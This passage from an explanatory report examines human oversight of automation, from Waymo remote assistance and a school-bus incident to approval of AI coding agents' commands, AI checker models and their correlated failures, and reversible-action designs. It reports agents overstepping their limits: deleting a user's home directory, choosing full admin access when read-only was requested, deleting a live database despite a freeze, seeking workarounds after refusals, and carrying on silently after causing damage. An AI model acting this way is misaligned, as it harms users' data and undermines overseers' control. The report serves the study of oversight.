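The next month, an agent's mistake led to another violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan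 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. Nobody was hurt.

The car worked as its designers intended until it received the answer: it stopped, detected its uncertainty and asked the right question. The companies told Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when a cyclist is in the suggested path, because the sensors can detect the cyclist. In Austin the path was clear, and the danger lay in what the lights and stop arms meant. The car had asked for help because its software could not determine that meaning, so it had no good basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

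A second agent could check such answers. If each agent misjudges one scene in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong about only one scene in 10,000. But both would look at the same pictures, so anything that misled the first might also mislead the second.

A safer rule would make the car wait whenever there is a reasonable chance that a bus is loading. Suppose a minute's wait costs $1, passing a loading bus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a child, and a planner might value that loss at $10 million. Passing a loading bus then has an expected cost of $1,000, so the car should wait unless the probability that the bus is loading is below 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two costs is so large that one agent's "No" should probably not have been enough to let the car pass.

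### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles.

Waymo argued that the number of requests was a trade secret and a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, thought that figures from different companies would be misleading because nobody has standardised them. Aurora wrote only that the frequency of requests varies.

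Waymo has a point about driving ability, because a cautious car may ask more questions than a reckless one. But judging whether 70 agents are enough requires knowing how many requests arrive at the busiest times and how long the answers take. The public figures set only a loose upper limit on the number of requests. Seventy agents who spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused could answer about 1.4 million a week, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. If they were busy 36% of the time, as in the earlier example, they would answer one for every 8 miles. The true number of requests could be far lower. A regulator could ask for the slowest answer times each month without requiring the companies to reveal much about their software.

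The companies were more open about signal delays, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to US centres, 250 to centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to staff, 80 in return |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's office treats the wide range as a serious risk, and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. That research matters for Tesla, whose staff sometimes drive, but less for staff who only answer questions, because the car has to handle sudden dangers itself. In San Francisco, a queue caused the harmful delays, which lasted minutes.

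The report also criticises Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Knowing local traffic rules does matter for questions about school buses, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was working in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented that mistake.

### How the questions change as the software improves

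Motional, another driverless car company, told Markey that about 90% of its staff's interactions with vehicles in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. It said the share fell to about 6% after it improved its software for changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

These percentages do not show whether the total number of requests fell, or by how much. Suppose the vehicles made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 about obstacles and 10 about other things. If they still make 10 requests about other things over that distance, and those are now 94% of the total, the total is fewer than 11. If the total is still 100, requests about other things have risen from 10 to 94. Motional didn't say which case is closer to the truth, though the improvement in its software makes a fall in the total more likely.

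The remaining requests may also be harder. If a question about an obstacle takes 20 seconds and any other question takes 60, the original 100 requests needed 2,400 seconds of work. The 11 or so left in the first case need about 610 seconds. The number of requests has fallen by 89% but the work by only 74%, because the average request now takes 58 seconds instead of 24. A company that cut its staff in line with the number of requests would have too few people. The agents would also get less practice with ordinary scenes, the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators. The unusual events that remain are also more likely to affect many cars at once.

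### Rules for remote staff

After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey later asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. There was no federal standard for remote assistance when his office published its findings.

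California has gone further with rules its vehicle department adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. The rules set standards for the training and qualifications of remote staff and require companies to report vehicles that get stuck. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's request. A state law made the 30-second limit for hotline calls compulsory from 1 July 2026.

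The April rules also let the department restrict where, when and how fast a company's cars may drive. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too. Such a limit can guard against failures even when a car doesn't ask for help, as when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

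Legislators also considered fixing the ratio of remote staff to taxis. An early version of a California bill, SB 1246, required one remote assistant or driver for every three driverless taxis, according to the California Legislature, and a later version required one for every five. With 3,000 taxis in service around the clock, the later ratio would require 600 people on duty. At $30 an hour, they would cost about $7.60 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, compared with about $0.90 for 70 people. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help.

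That objection is sound. If each request takes 30 seconds, 600 agents could answer 72,000 an hour, six times as many as arrive in the example with 1,500 cars. The committee's analysis cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person can effectively supervise five to seven vehicles. But the people in that study, unlike Waymo's agents, monitored vehicles continuously.

The bill that the governor signed on 30 September 2026 does not set a ratio. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. A company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it identifies in its own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request for help. If a shared fault disables much of its fleet, the company must tell the local authorities where the cars are and send technicians to any that it cannot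 recover remotely. Courts can fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician.

Basing the requirement on peak demand is better than using a ratio, because a company can meet it either by hiring people or by reducing how often its cars request help. But each company estimates its own peak communications demand, and a planner who assumed that requests were independent would have found Waymo's capacity ample on the morning of the power cut. The law also excuses slow answers when the mobile network fails for reasons outside the company's control. After a severe earthquake, the cars might have to rely on their own fallback, and on technicians who can still reach them by road.

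## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

The first AI coding agents needed human input much more often than Waymo's cars, which request it only when their software is uncertain. The agents' makers required them to get permission before almost every command that could change anything. A coding task can usually wait for an answer, but one person may receive dozens or hundreds of requests a day, nearly all for harmless commands, and soon stops reading them.

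### Why coding agents ask permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that can act on the user's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a fault in an app. The model replies with a step, such as reading a file, changing it or running a command. The program carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that this cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

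A coding agent acts with the user's access rights, so it can delete anything the user can. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover the files, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of them. People rarely post about sessions that went well, so we can't tell from the reports how often agents do harm. But such losses explain why the agents' makers wanted a person to see each command before it ran.

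Approval fatigue develops because each harmless request gives the user a reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. Reading requests also takes time, and the agent is idle until the user answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even careful reading may not help much. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code that file contains.

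The same group then surveyed other practitioners, and 107 of them answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the command requests.

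People could read every request and still approve 97%, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. Most of the rejected plans were probably not dangerous either, since a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But the contrast suggests that people are willing to refuse requests about things they have an opinion on.

### A test with planted commands

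To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions.

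The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker stopped 89%. The published totals let readers calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Checker blocked the command | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the checker would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just 5% of the commands that the checker missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

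Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's refusal rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

These rates change the earlier estimate of what a review is worth, which assumed that 0.1% of decisions are wrong, an error costs $500, and a thirty-second review costs $0.25.

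| Reviewer | Errors caught | Average loss prevented per command |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the earlier example | 80% | $0.40 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.09 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $0.07 |
| Testers after 50 requests | 5% | $0.03 |
| Automatic checker | 89% | $0.45 |

At the testers' overall rate, a review prevents about $0.07 of loss but costs $0.25. Clicking "approve" after three seconds uses only $0.025 of paid time, so very quick approvals might still prevent more loss than they cost. But that figure leaves out the interruption to the person's other work and the time the agent spends waiting. If an error would cost $50,000 instead of $500, a review at the testers' rate would prevent an average loss of $6.80, far more than the review costs.

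### Weaknesses in the evidence

Anthropic organised the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have harmed them. Developers whose own files were at risk might check more carefully. However, people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. The decline during a session may also partly reflect differences between testers. Unless the position of the planted command was random, testers who had clicked through 50 requests before it appeared may have been hastier from the start.

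The study as published gives no rate of wrongly blocked safe commands. This matters because a checker that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones but be useless. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, provides some evidence. In 10,000 real actions from sessions run by the company's employees, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the checker catches 89% of those, it would make four or five wrong blocks for each right one. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the work, but it would be a much bigger problem if a person had to resolve every wrong block.

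The earlier tests also included 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The checker missed 17% of these. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% it missed in the later study.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

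This comparison is weaker than the one with testers. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. If the model that graded the sessions tended to miss the same kinds of harm as the checker, it would have overlooked some of the harm that the checker let through. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, which would make auto mode slightly worse.

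The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that correcting for the first study's flaws probably would not reverse it for obviously dangerous commands. It is uncertain how a careful developer would compare with the checker on less obvious ones.

### A second model as reviewer

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent can read and search files without the checker's review, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control (software that keeps earlier versions). Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the checker unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

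Anthropic says the checker works in two passes. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and is deliberately biased towards blocking. Alone, it would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions. The second, slower pass reasons about the actions the first one flagged and releases most of the harmless ones, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations of them, so it has to judge the actions themselves.

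The checker looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed at systems the user has not marked as trusted, and then assesses whether the user authorised them. In one case inside the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing records. The agent chose a role that would have granted full administrative control, and the checker blocked it. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user.

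After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it stops instead.

The checker should always refuse some actions, such as sending private code or passwords outside the organisation. Users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves to do one of these. These refusals resemble the hard limits in trading, but enforcing a trading limit only requires comparing two numbers. Here a model must first classify the action as forbidden, so the refusals are only as reliable as the model's classifications.

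A further weakness is that the reviewer may resemble what it reviews. The checker described in the earlier post was a Claude model, like the agent whose actions it judged. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that models with similar training may fail on the same cases, so a low error rate for each does not guarantee a low rate for the pair. If b(x) is the chance that the first model makes an error in case x, and t(x) the chance that the second misses it, then

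share of cases with an uncaught error = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both models. Suppose that a tenth of cases are hard, that each model fails in 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, and that within each group their failures are independent. Each model then fails in 10% of cases overall, and both fail in 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of cases, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were independent across all cases.

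Related models used to build, defend and test software may fail together, but Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly. Studies do show that programs written by different models fail the same tests more often than chance would predict. Checking code with another company's model helps somewhat, though companies train on much of the same public data. Ordinary programs that test exact properties, such as whether code misuses memory, are more independent. But they cannot tell whether the user asked for the right thing, so people still have to decide that.

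Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run an organisation's live services. In its earlier post, it describes the 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off the requests, but arguably worse for anyone who read each one carefully.

### When more requests make review worse

Fewer requests could make people safer even without a better checker. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated reviewer whose attention declines. An AI model gives each of 125 actions a risk score, and the system refers those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points per request until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with full attention for 25 requests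 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action on the 45th.

| Requests handled with full attention | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the system refers too few actions, dangerous ones run without review, but if it refers too many, harmless requests use up the attention that the dangerous ones need. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The losses are also high because the test set contained many deliberately difficult cases. The testers in the company's study did become less reliable as requests accumulated, but they started at 17%, not 100%, so the simulation is optimistic about the reviewer.

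Deciding which actions to refer to a human is also a matter of judgement. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three different roles. As a pragmatic reviewer it called 87 safe, and as a cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ by more or less, but a single threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also reduce the number of requests by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 lounge pass.

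One group approved every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | A model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
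| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, although only their difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent later asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked every unrequested action in that category without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known this beforehand, so "ask" was a reasonable choice even though it protected them poorly.

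People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, while the software testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language, about familiar things such as money and messages. Seven of the 18 deserved a refusal, so refusing never became unusual. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the group blocked 68%. When requests are few and easy to understand, people can evidently do much better than the testers did.

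The second group's result shows a weakness in having a machine refer doubtful actions to a person. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46%. Claude Code's checker avoids much of this problem by refusing an action outright, although the user can still authorise many blocked actions afterwards.

### Actions that can be undone

Another way to limit requests is to ask only about actions that nobody can reverse. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", a set of actions that the machine may take without asking, with bounds on each. Every action inside it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine then acts at full speed and people audit the results later. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if they can't wait, the machine must not take them.

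Review is worth less when actions are easy to reverse, because each error does less damage. If undoing a mistake costs $5 instead of $500, and one command in a thousand is a mistake, even a perfect reviewer prevents an average loss of only half a cent per command, which is less than the cost of a thirty-second check. In a 2025 incident that Ghanem describes, an agent deleted a company's live database despite the user's declared freeze on changes, but the user recovered the data from a stored copy.

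Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes more of an agent's actions reversible. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also records the state after each command, so the agent can see what the command did and return to an earlier state if something went wrong. Reading a secret is irreversible, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent opens a protected file.

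Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes remained separate, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. But a user who accepts the final batch of changes without reading it gains little from YoloFS. It also covers only files, so it can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

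For everyday reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a way to undo the action afterwards. This veto window is much safer than a missile crew's, because a user who misses it can still reverse the result.

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the damage in time. In 68% of the public reports that described how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Most users noticed at once, but some discovered the loss only later, when a backup might no longer exist. An organisation that relies on undoing mistakes therefore has to keep old versions long enough to cover the mistakes that take longest to notice.

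### Reviewing plans and finished work

Once a machine checks the individual commands, people can spend their time on the plan and the result. Reviewing two hundred requests at three seconds each takes ten minutes, and no one can judge much in three seconds. A person could instead spend five minutes on the plan and five on the finished work. People are also better at reviewing a plan in one respect, because they know what they want better than any checker does.

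Practitioners already work this way to some extent. Of the 115 respondents to the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand. Asked how they oversee agents, 52% said they checked the result at the end, and half said they set limits in advance. The interviews suggest that this kind of review also becomes less thorough when time is short. One developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would test it without reading any of it, and ship it if it worked.

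The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but there is no figure comparable to the 13.6% for how many dangerous plans they would catch. An agent may also depart from an approved plan. Reviewing the finished work can reveal this, but only after the agent has acted, so this method depends on being able to undo the changes. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users rule out a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one command will often look for another way to reach the same goal.

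### Whether better design could keep people in the loop

Command-by-command approval might work poorly more because the requests are badly designed than because of a limit on what people can do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers have made users responsible for oversight without giving them the means to do it. They want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as being as important as the agent's abilities.

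Some of their proposals deliberately slow the user down at important moments. The user might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or say what assumption their approval depends on. Others reduce the number of decisions by grouping related changes. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work themselves, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. They could also insert known errors in the agent's output, and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training.

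Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will learn to use agents sensibly, as they did search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Better explanations and logs would help, but a tired user may not read them, and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the idea that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary. Developers often train models on people's approval, and if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training may reward confident output over good work.

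Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but report no trial of the whole set. The tester study suggests that breaks alone would achieve little, because even if they returned a tired person to the early rate of 17%, five in six dangerous commands would still get through. Planted errors look more promising because they show how well each reviewer is doing and make refusals less rare. But users may dislike the extra effort, and an employer could use the records to judge staff instead of helping them.

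They also propose having someone who doesn't benefit from the work review the agent's commands. A developer usually wants the task finished, which is a reason to approve them. A colleague would have less reason to, but no company could afford to have a second person review every command. If 100 developers each receive 100 requests a day, spending five minutes on each request would take 833 hours a day. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take a little over eight hours, about one person's working day.
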